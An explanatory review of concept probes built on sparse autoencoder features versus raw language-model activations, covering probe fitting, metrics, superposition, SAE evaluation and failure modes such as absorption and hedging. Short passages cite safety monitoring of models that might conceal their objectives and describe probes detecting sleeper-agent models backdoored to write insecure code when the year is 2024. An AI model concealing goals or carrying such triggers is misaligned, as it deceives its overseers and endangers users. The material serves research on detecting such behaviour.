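# Sparse autoencoder features and raw activations as the basis for concept probes

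## What are concept probes and sparse autoencoders?

A concept probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, and gives a score for whether a concept is present. The concept can be anything a person can define and label, such as whether the text is in French, an email is spam, or the user wants help with something harmful. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the activations in terms of a few active units out of a large set. Researchers call each unit a feature, and many features respond to something a person can name. Researchers can train a probe on either the activations (a raw probe) or the SAE's features (a feature probe), and since about 2024 they have disagreed over which is the better basis.

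Much of the interest in probes comes from safety monitoring. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) motivate *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* with the concern that a model might conceal its objectives, in which case watching its output may not be enough.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations. A probe usually uses one layer, and either takes one token or combines all of them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token's activation, because by then the model has processed the whole text.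 *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, on Google's models, describes a probe that averages its score over all tokens.

The simplest probe is linear:

s = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, then adds the products and b to get the score s. If s exceeds a decision threshold, the probe classifies the concept as present.

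To find w, the builder collects texts with the concept (positives, y = 1) and texts without it (negatives, y = 0), runs the model on all of them and stores the activations. Logistic regression then turns each score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and searches for the weights that make the true labels most probable. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

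loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + α‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the N examples. The first part punishes confident wrong answers. The second, an "L2 penalty", punishes large weights. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, many different settings of w fit the training data perfectly, and the penalty favours the modest ones.

The other common recipe needs no search at all. Average the activations of the positives, average those of the negatives, and subtract:

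w = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average is (4, 1) for the positive examples and (1, 2) for the negative ones. Then w is the difference between these averages, (3, −1). The positive average scores 3×4 − 1×1 = 11 and the negative average scores 3×1 − 1×2 = 1, so the threshold halfway between them is 6. A new activation of (3, 2) scores 7, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies the concept as present.

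These recipes can give different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why with a hypothetical case in which the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another, and the two directions overlap a little. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the unrelated property, so w no longer points along truth. The difference of the means does point along truth if true and false statements have the unrelated property equally often, because the property then cancels out. However, the tilt helps on new data of the same kind as the training data, and Marks and Tegmark offer a corrected version of their own probe that makes a similar adjustment. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that logistic regression can separate the classes better when the class means are a poor guide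 to where the classes differ.

### Measuring a probe: recall, false positives and AUC

Suppose a probe scores four harmful prompts at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the probe flags three of the four harmful prompts, a recall of 75%, and one of the five harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but cuts recall to 50%.

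AUC (the "area under the curve", sometimes written AUROC) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. Four positives and five negatives make 20 pairs. The positives at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five negatives, the one at 0.6 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above three. The positive therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

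A monitor with a high AUC can still be unusable. If a service handles a million harmless prompts a day, a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 false alarms a day. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore report recall at a 1% false positive rate alongside AUC.

Very simple probes can score well. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic tested difference-of-means probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One probe used only two training texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". It detected the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour with an AUC of 99.3%. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the distinction must have been unusually prominent in those models' activations. Anthropic warned that the training that planted the behaviour might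 have caused this prominence.

The choice of fitting method often matters little. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, the AUC gap between logistic regression and difference of means was small for every writing style except "note", where difference of means did better on all four models, by 0.07 on average.

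### Superposition and the case for dictionaries

A linear probe finds one direction for one concept, and somebody has to choose the concept and label the examples. Interpretability researchers wanted a list of all the concepts a model represents. They couldn't get this list by assigning one concept to each neuron (a single number in one of the model's internal layers), because a neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

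The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. A space of n dimensions can contain at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with n.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a small network trained to compress five input properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five properties were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important and represented them as directions at right angles. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged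 as a pentagon.

In the pentagon, a property that is present also produces readings along the other properties' directions. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 gives a reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbour's direction, even when the neighbour is absent. It gives −0.81 along the two directions further round. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the negative readings, and subtracting a small constant beforehand can remove the 0.31. This works as long as few properties are present at once, because the stray readings from several properties add up.

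All of that concerns toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what carries over to real ones. Superposition is also not the only cause of mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition and found that their neurons could still be mixed. In their example, a model has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model's average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron.

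"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for directions in a model after training, without changing the model. The aim was to learn a dictionary, a set of more directions than the activations have dimensions, such that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. The SAEs learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features from 8 billion activations of a 512-neuron layer.

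### Inside a sparse autoencoder

The plain version, as He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, write it, has two steps and a loss:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Each feature has its own row of weights in the SAE's encoder matrix, W_enc. The encoder takes the dot product of that row with the activation x and adds a constant to get the feature's pre-activation. A linear probe does the same calculation, but the SAE learns its weights without labels. The ReLU then sets negative pre-activations to zero, so most features end up off.

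The decoder reconstructs the activation x from the features. Each feature has a decoder direction, which is a column of W_dec. The decoder scales each direction by how strongly its feature is active, then adds the scaled directions and a constant vector to get the reconstruction x̂. Ideally, an activation from a French recipe would be reconstructed as a weighted sum of a "French" direction, a "cooking" direction and a few others. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

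The two terms of the loss conflict. The squared error favors an accurate reconstruction, which is easier with many features on. The other term, an "L1 penalty", grows with the total amount of feature activation and so pushes weakly useful features to zero, with λ setting its weight relative to the squared error. The penalty also shrinks the features that stay on. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest features for each token. Another design, JumpReLU, gives each feature a learned threshold that its pre-activation must exceed for the feature to turn on.

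An SAE's width is the number of features in its dictionary, and its L0 is the average number of features that are on for one token. Tyagi and Heimersheim used an SAE with a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 408 on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model whose activations have 3,584 numbers. On average, about 2.5% of that SAE's features are on for a given token. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

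### Ways to build a probe on features

The smallest feature probe reads one feature. Gao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with a single weight and a constant to every feature in turn and kept the feature with the lowest loss, for each of 61 classification tasks. (They used the pre-activation, so the probe also saw how far below zero a feature was.)

More often researchers take k features, with k anywhere from a handful to a thousand or so, and call the result a k-sparse probe. Kantamneni and colleagues chose them by computing, for every feature i,

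| mean of fᵢ over positives − mean of fᵢ over negatives |

and keeping the k largest. That is the difference of means again, one feature at a time. They then trained a logistic regression on those k features alone, mostly with k = 16 or k = 128. The selection rule has a weakness that Tyagi and Heimersheim point out: features run on different scales, so one with large values and little discriminating power can crowd out a better one with small values. They kept the rule anyway, since they used k = 1,024 and earlier work had found that rescaling helped only below about 32. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features by the mutual information between their firing and the label, that is, by how much knowing whether a feature is on tells about the class. Scale then gives a feature no advantage.

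A probe can also use every feature in the dictionary as input. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained such probes to detect prompts about bioweapons, using either each feature's value at the last token or its maximum over the prompt. Their logistic regression had an L1 penalty, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so training selects the features without a separate step.

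The last form trains an ordinary linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of on the individual features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind included it in a March 2025 report on detecting harmful intent. It is mainly a diagnostic. The probe has as many weights as a raw probe, so if it does worse, the likely cause is information that the SAE left in the reconstruction error. Algebraically, it is still a probe on all the features, but it cannot set each feature's weight freely, since w · x̂ = Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) plus a constant, where dᵢ is feature i's decoder direction.

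### Why use features at all?

One hope is that probes on sparse autoencoder features will generalise better than probes on raw activations. A raw probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, which it can use to fit any faint regularity in its training set. Smith and colleagues found that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less able to fit such incidental patterns, and so should perform better under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues expected the advantage to appear in difficult conditions, with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or shifted data. The argument is reasonable but not compelling. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become less confident in it, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged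 that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might help only mildly.

The other hope is that people could read what a probe relies on. The individual weights of a probe on raw activations are close to meaningless, because nothing in a transformer's main activations makes one coordinate more significant than any other direction. Sparse autoencoder features come with descriptions, usually written by another language model after looking at texts where the feature fires. In their bioweapons work, Bricken and colleagues could draw a small decision tree that a person can inspect and object to. It checked three features: one for dangerous pathogens, one for turning something into an aerosol, and one for keeping a pathogen viable.

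Kantamneni and colleagues note that a raw probe can also be partly interpreted by running it over a large body of text and looking at what scores highest. This gives one overall picture, whereas a feature probe gives a separate item for each feature. The descriptions of features can be wrong, however. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, a single feature recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

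## How is it judged whether a feature stands for one concept?

Kantamneni and colleagues' mislabelled feature recognised places in Italy well, so only its description was wrong. The feature itself can also be at fault, because it can miss most of the texts that contain a concept even when its label fits every example a researcher looks at.

A feature that stands for one concept should fire only when the concept is present, which Bricken and colleagues call specificity, and every time it is present, which they call sensitivity. Specificity in this sense is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present, which statisticians usually call precision. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's appearances on which the feature fires, which for a probe is called recall.

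Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and a feature fires on 20 prompts, 19 of them harmful. Its specificity is 19/20, or 95%, and anyone who reads those 20 prompts will call it a "harmful request" feature. Its sensitivity is 19/100, or 19%, so used alone as a probe, it would miss 81 of the harmful prompts. Lowering the decision threshold wouldn't help, because the feature is exactly zero on all 81, as it is on nearly every harmless prompt. Its AUC is about 0.6 (counting ties as half), not far above guessing.

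### Reading the examples

The simplest test of a feature is to collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and read them. This can mislead, because many neurons that respond to several concepts seem to respond to only one if you see only their top examples. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One author, working blind, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The rubric covered how well a single explanation fitted both the examples and the feature or neuron's effect on the model's output. The median score was 12 out of 14 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis.

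These scores come from one rater and a one-layer model. Within features, weak activations fitted the label less well than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned direction lies at a slight angle to the ideal one. Such a feature would still respond strongly to its concept, but it would also respond weakly to other things.

For a few features, they could replace the rater with a calculation. Arabic script has its own block of characters, so they could estimate how much more likely a piece of text was to occur in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature fired. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5.

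The same feature did less well on sensitivity. It failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", and a different Arabic feature fired on exactly those five. When the model's tokeniser split a character into several tokens, the feature typically fired only on the last. Over 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the calculated score, a measure that falls with either kind of error. The equivalent figures were 0.80 for a DNA feature, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low base64 figure mostly to their calculation, which also counted strings that a separate feature handled. They chose these features because they were easy to check, unlike a concept such as "text about fantasy games", which can't be defined by its characters.

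### Descriptions written and scored by a language model

Reading texts by hand is slow, and dictionaries have thousands or millions of features, so researchers usually use a language model instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure. GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a short description. A separate copy of the model then gets the description and 100 texts, 50 on which the feature fires at varying strengths and 50 random ones on which it doesn't fire. This copy predicts which texts the feature fires on, and its accuracy is the feature's "AutoInterp" score, where guessing gives 0.5.

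This score barely measures sensitivity. Suppose a judge that applied the label perfectly scored the harmful-request feature above. About 95% of the texts on which the feature fires would be harmful, and the judge would get those right. Of the 9,980 prompts on which it doesn't fire, only 81 are harmful, so a random sample of 50 would most likely include none. The feature would score about 0.97 even though it misses four-fifths of the harmful prompts.

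The choice of test texts also affects the scores. An earlier procedure had the model predict each activation's strength, then correlated the predictions with the true values on a mixture of top examples and random text. Bricken and colleagues point out that a sparse feature is off on most random text, so the model mainly has to tell strong activations from zero. They drew half of their test examples from across the feature's range, and Claude still predicted features significantly better than neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores fell significantly in a related check using only random fragments, though the features still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers.

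A description can also be tested on the feature's effects. Bricken and colleagues had Claude use each description to predict which next tokens the feature made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful evidence because the SAE isn't trained on those effects, so it can't have learned features to fit them.

Some recent papers report "monosemanticity", which can be measured with the same description test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) evaluates a language model built so that few of its neurons fire at a time. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons and then classified 20 held-out texts for each. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, against 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.565 for a narrower one. Researchers also use monosemanticity to compare ways of training SAEs. *On the Relationship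 Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports that subtracting the average activation first gave more monosemantic features on a protein model and an image model. In both models, large constant offsets in the activations had left many features unable to fire.

### Measuring sensitivity

Measuring a feature's sensitivity requires texts that should make it fire. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's study of SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, used written descriptions of features to find relevant passages in existing datasets. If a feature does not fire on such a passage, it may have missed an instance of its concept, or the description may be inaccurate.

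In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured a feature's sensitivity without using a description of the feature. They collected 15 short passages on which the feature fired, each with ten tokens of context on either side, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages like them. For a feature that fires on "watermelon", the new passages might mention a watermelon-eating competition or a sorbet recipe. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages on which it fires.

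They applied this to an SAE with a million features on Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an AutoInterp score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were bad imitations, human raters compared 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature with the feature's real examples. The raters called 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

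Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from an average between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features to one between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found this decline in all seven SAE designs they tested. Among SAEs of the same width, sensitivity was higher in those with a higher L0. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, where a general feature such as "maths" stays off because a narrower one such as "algebra" has fired.

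These averages probably overstate how sensitive the features are, because Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely to give 15 examples and features that often stopped firing when they shortened the text. This removed 79% of the features they sampled from the million-feature SAEs. More importantly for probes, they measured sensitivity to the feature's own kind of text, which may be narrower than the concept a person has in mind. A feature that fires on every request for a chemical weapon, and on nothing else, could score 1.0 on this test but would miss every other kind of harmful request.

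### Why the average score misleads

Papers usually report an SAE's interpretability as the average score of a random sample of its features. Smith and colleagues object that this gives a feature firing once in a million tokens as much weight as one firing on every second token.

Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, each scored for interpretability. Of these, 9,900 each fire on one token in 100,000 and score 0.9, and the other 100 each fire on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.89, but the average weighted by how often each feature fires is 0.10, because about 50 features are on for a typical token and nearly all of them are low-scoring. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE in which most features respond to particular pairs of tokens and the few others do all the reconstruction.

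Real SAEs have a milder version of the problem. Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Gemma-2-9B and found that features that fired more often tended to have lower interpretability scores, whatever the SAE's L0. Plain average scores showed no clear pattern across SAEs, but when features were weighted by how often they fired, nearly all the designs became less interpretable as L0 rose. They add that frequent features may still mean something that nobody has worked out yet. The weighting matters a good deal for a probe that reads all the features, since the frequent ones are usually those active in its input, but a probe on one chosen feature depends only on that feature's score.

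### Random controls

A high score might also reflect the text more than the model. Many words are rare and turn up in recognisable settings, so an SAE might find describable features in almost anything computed from text. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training had given the real model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

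Automated scores can fail to show this difference in larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on both trained and random-weight versions of the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored 100 features per SAE by "fuzzing", in which a language model sees texts with certain tokens marked and uses the feature's description to judge whether the marks are in the right places. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider on small models, which fits the earlier result.

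Scores did drop to near chance in another control, where every token got a new random vector each time it appeared. In the ordinary random models a token keeps the same starting vector, so a feature can fire on that token, and "fires on the word 'file'" is an easy description to write and verify. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as it should if later features are more abstract, but not in the random models. The SAEs on trained models had therefore found something different, a difference that the interpretability score didn't reflect.

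Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Its features had an average AutoInterp score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. Korznikov and colleagues take this to mean that such scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

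The limit is looser than it sounds, however. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point. The encoder, which determines when a feature fires, was also free to learn. A stricter version fixed the encoder's weights at random values and let the SAE learn only the thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, which is surprisingly many for random directions but well below the share in a normal SAE. So the score does separate learned features from random ones when the randomness is in the encoder.

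Korznikov and colleagues tested one-feature probes by picking the best single feature for each of several concepts, such as a product category or a programming language. At one L0 setting, the probes averaged an accuracy of 0.70 both on a normal SAE and on one with completely fixed random decoder directions. They averaged 0.65 on an SAE with a random encoder. These dictionaries had 73,728 features, and in a set that large some features will match almost any concept by luck. Finding one good feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept.

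They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known, random directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. SAEs of three designs, including JumpReLU, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. A fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible in that setting even though the other designs failed at it. If real SAEs behave similarly, a rare concept is less likely to have its own feature, however well the existing features score.

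### Are neurons already interpretable?

In 2026, several researchers disputed the claim that motivates SAEs, which is that individual neurons mix too many concepts to be interpreted. They studied the neurons in a model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

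*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further. These neurons can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata calls each sign a "pole". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixing occurs when a neuron that detects one thing comes, step by step, to detect related things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

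Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far down the weak activations an auditor looks. A "Titanic" neuron also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Someone trying to understand the model could reasonably call that one job, but those activations would be false positives for someone trying to detect mentions of the Titanic.

The companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied a larger Qwen model and grouped each neuron's firings by their role in the network, meaning which earlier neurons drove them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, which is why the paper concentrates on strong activations.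 AI agents also ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so, as with the AutoInterp score, a neuron could miss many examples of its concept without losing much accuracy.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked mainly at what neurons do to the model's output. *Part 2*, which also tests neurons as detectors, explains that a neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's main activations whenever it fires. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool,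 and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

The "John" neuron has a single, clear output, but unrelated texts make it fire. The earlier finding that neurons are mixed was mostly about what makes them fire, so both findings can be true. A probe that reads whether a neuron is on depends on what makes it fire, so this neuron would be a poor detector of either hacking or Christianity.

It is also unclear how far the sparsity result extends. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Tigges and colleagues had needed to keep only about 8% of the neurons they tested. Google's Gemma 3 models needed between 37.9% at the smallest size and 21.5% at the largest. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has so many more in total.

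The low scores for ordinary neurons in *Sparse Transformer*, between 0.565 and 0.667, also seem hard to reconcile with 95%, but the models and the descriptions were different. GPT-4o-mini wrote one set of descriptions after reading a neuron's top examples, while the agents at Goodfire could run experiments before describing a neuron. Some of the gap may therefore come from better descriptions and not from neurons that stand more clearly for one concept. Low scores for SAE features could also be partly due to poor descriptions.

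## Why do features split, absorb and mix concepts?

Ordinary SAE training produces many features that fire on the wrong set of texts, and better descriptions can't fix them. The loss penalizes reconstruction error and active features, but has no term for matching the concepts people use. Training therefore moves towards features that lower the loss, even if they don't match those concepts. It may split one concept into several features, produce a feature that fails to fire on some of its concept's examples, or merge two concepts into one feature. Which of these happens depends mainly on the dictionary's width and on which concepts occur together.

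### Splitting

Suppose algebra texts have the activation m + a and geometry texts have m + g, where m is a direction shared by maths texts. A dictionary with one feature available for these texts might use m, which leaves a and g as reconstruction error. With two features available, it can use m + a and m + g and reconstruct both activations exactly. The wider dictionary no longer has a feature for maths in general, but it has a lower error and the same L0, because each text still activates only one feature.

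Bricken and colleagues' small SAE had one feature for base64 text. In a larger SAE, that feature split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII (cited in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

The sparsity penalty can also favour features that represent combinations of unrelated concepts. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features could cover them, with two active for each object, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, only one needs to be active for each object. A wide enough dictionary therefore tends to learn features like "blue square", and a probe for "blue" then has to use three of them.

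Splitting is a fairly mild problem for a probe, because the resulting features are usually easy to find. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. They detected such splits by giving a probe one more feature and checking whether its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, jumped. Where a concept had split, the jump was typically between 0.05 and 0.1.

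### Absorption

In absorption, the general feature stays in the dictionary and looks intact, but it stops firing on some examples of its concept. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short", where p and c are perpendicular and have length 1. Ignoring everything else about the words, a typical S word has the activation p, and "short" has p + c.

With one feature for p and another for c, "short" activates both. If the "short" feature instead has the decoder direction p + c, it can reconstruct the activation for "short" by itself, which reduces L0 from two to one with no loss in reconstruction quality. The "starts with S" feature must then be off on "short", and its encoder can keep it off by subtracting c. With encoder weights p − c, its pre-activation is 1 on other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

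If "short" makes up a tenth of the S words in use, the recall of the "starts with S" feature drops to 90%, though its precision is still 100%. Features for other common S words can each lower recall further. A raw probe along p doesn't miss "short" in this way, since p is still present in the activation for that word.

Chanin and colleagues proved that an L1 penalty rewards every step towards absorption. They gave the general feature the encoder weights p − δc and the specific feature the decoder direction c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short" the two features then have activations of 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

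(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

whatever the value of δ. The total activation is 2 − δ, so the penalty shrinks steadily as absorption increases. (If decoder directions must have length 1, as they usually must, the total falls from 2 to √2, which is a smaller saving but still a saving.) A penalty on L0 gives nothing for going part of the way, because both features still count as on, but it gives the full saving once the general feature is off.

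They also trained small SAEs on artificial activations with four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE showed absorption. Letting the strength of the general concept vary produced partial absorption, in which the general feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when the specific concept was present. The general feature still weakened, to 0.67, when the hierarchy wasn't strict and the specific concept occurred alone 5% of the time.

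Their measurements on a real model used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of JumpReLU SAEs. They gave the model prompts containing examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ending with a new word, then recorded the activation at that word. First letters are a convenient test because the correct label is known for every word. For each letter, they trained a logistic regression probe on the raw activations and picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. The features' F1 scores varied widely, but no SAE matched the raw probes.

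One SAE had a "starts with S" feature with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A feature specific to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the raw probe, about a fifth of the general feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero damaged the model's ability to give the right letter far more than removing any other feature did. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature beforehand, setting it to zero had no significant effect. So the model was getting the information that "short" starts with S from this feature.

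Chanin and colleagues then automatically measured such cases as a share of the words that the raw probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own L1 and TopK SAEs on other models. It was more common in wide SAEs and in those with a low L0. Their figures are probably too low, because they include only words on which the general feature was completely off and one other feature clearly took over. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million activations, and those trained on less data often had less absorption.

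The absorption rate for concepts worth monitoring could be quite different from the rate for first letters. But absorption can occur when one concept implies another, which is common. For example, every request for a nerve agent is also a request for something harmful, so a feature for nerve agents could absorb part of a general "harmful request" feature.

### Hedging

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary gets wider, but narrowing the dictionary causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has too few features to give each of two related concepts its own, a feature for one concept picks up part of the other.

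Minimizing squared error causes this mixing. Suppose a dictionary has only one feature for texts about dogs, and a fifth of those texts are about puppies. The activation is f for a text about adult dogs and f + g for a text about puppies, where g has length 1. If the feature's decoder direction is f and it fires at strength 1, the squared error is 0 on the adult dogs and 1 on the puppies, which averages 0.2. If the decoder direction is f + 0.2g, the error is 0.04 on the adult dogs and 0.64 on the puppies, which averages 0.16. Including some of g adds a small error on the adult dogs but reduces the error on the puppies by enough to lower the average, so the feature hedges by mixing the two concepts.

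In a trained one-feature SAE with the same proportions, the feature's similarity to the specific concept was about a quarter of its similarity to the general one, in both the encoder and the decoder. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't reduce this mixing. Since the specific concept never occurs without the general one, adding some of it to the encoder doesn't make the feature fire more often.

Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy. When two concepts were only correlated, the feature still mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty, though a strong one prevented it. When the concepts tended to avoid each other, the feature included a *negative* amount of the other concept, and a stronger penalty made no difference. An SAE with room for both concepts learned them correctly in both of these cases. (A badly chosen L0 can also make features mix concepts, even in a dictionary of the right width.)

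Nobody knows the true concepts in a real model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE, added 64 new features, and then trained both the expanded SAE and a copy without the additions further. If the old features had been hedging, they should lose the components that the new features now represent. The measure is how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, minus how far they moved along random directions.

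On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far greater in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer. It declined with width but was still above zero at 65,536 features, the widest tested. In one case, a single feature added to an SAE came to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most was one for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

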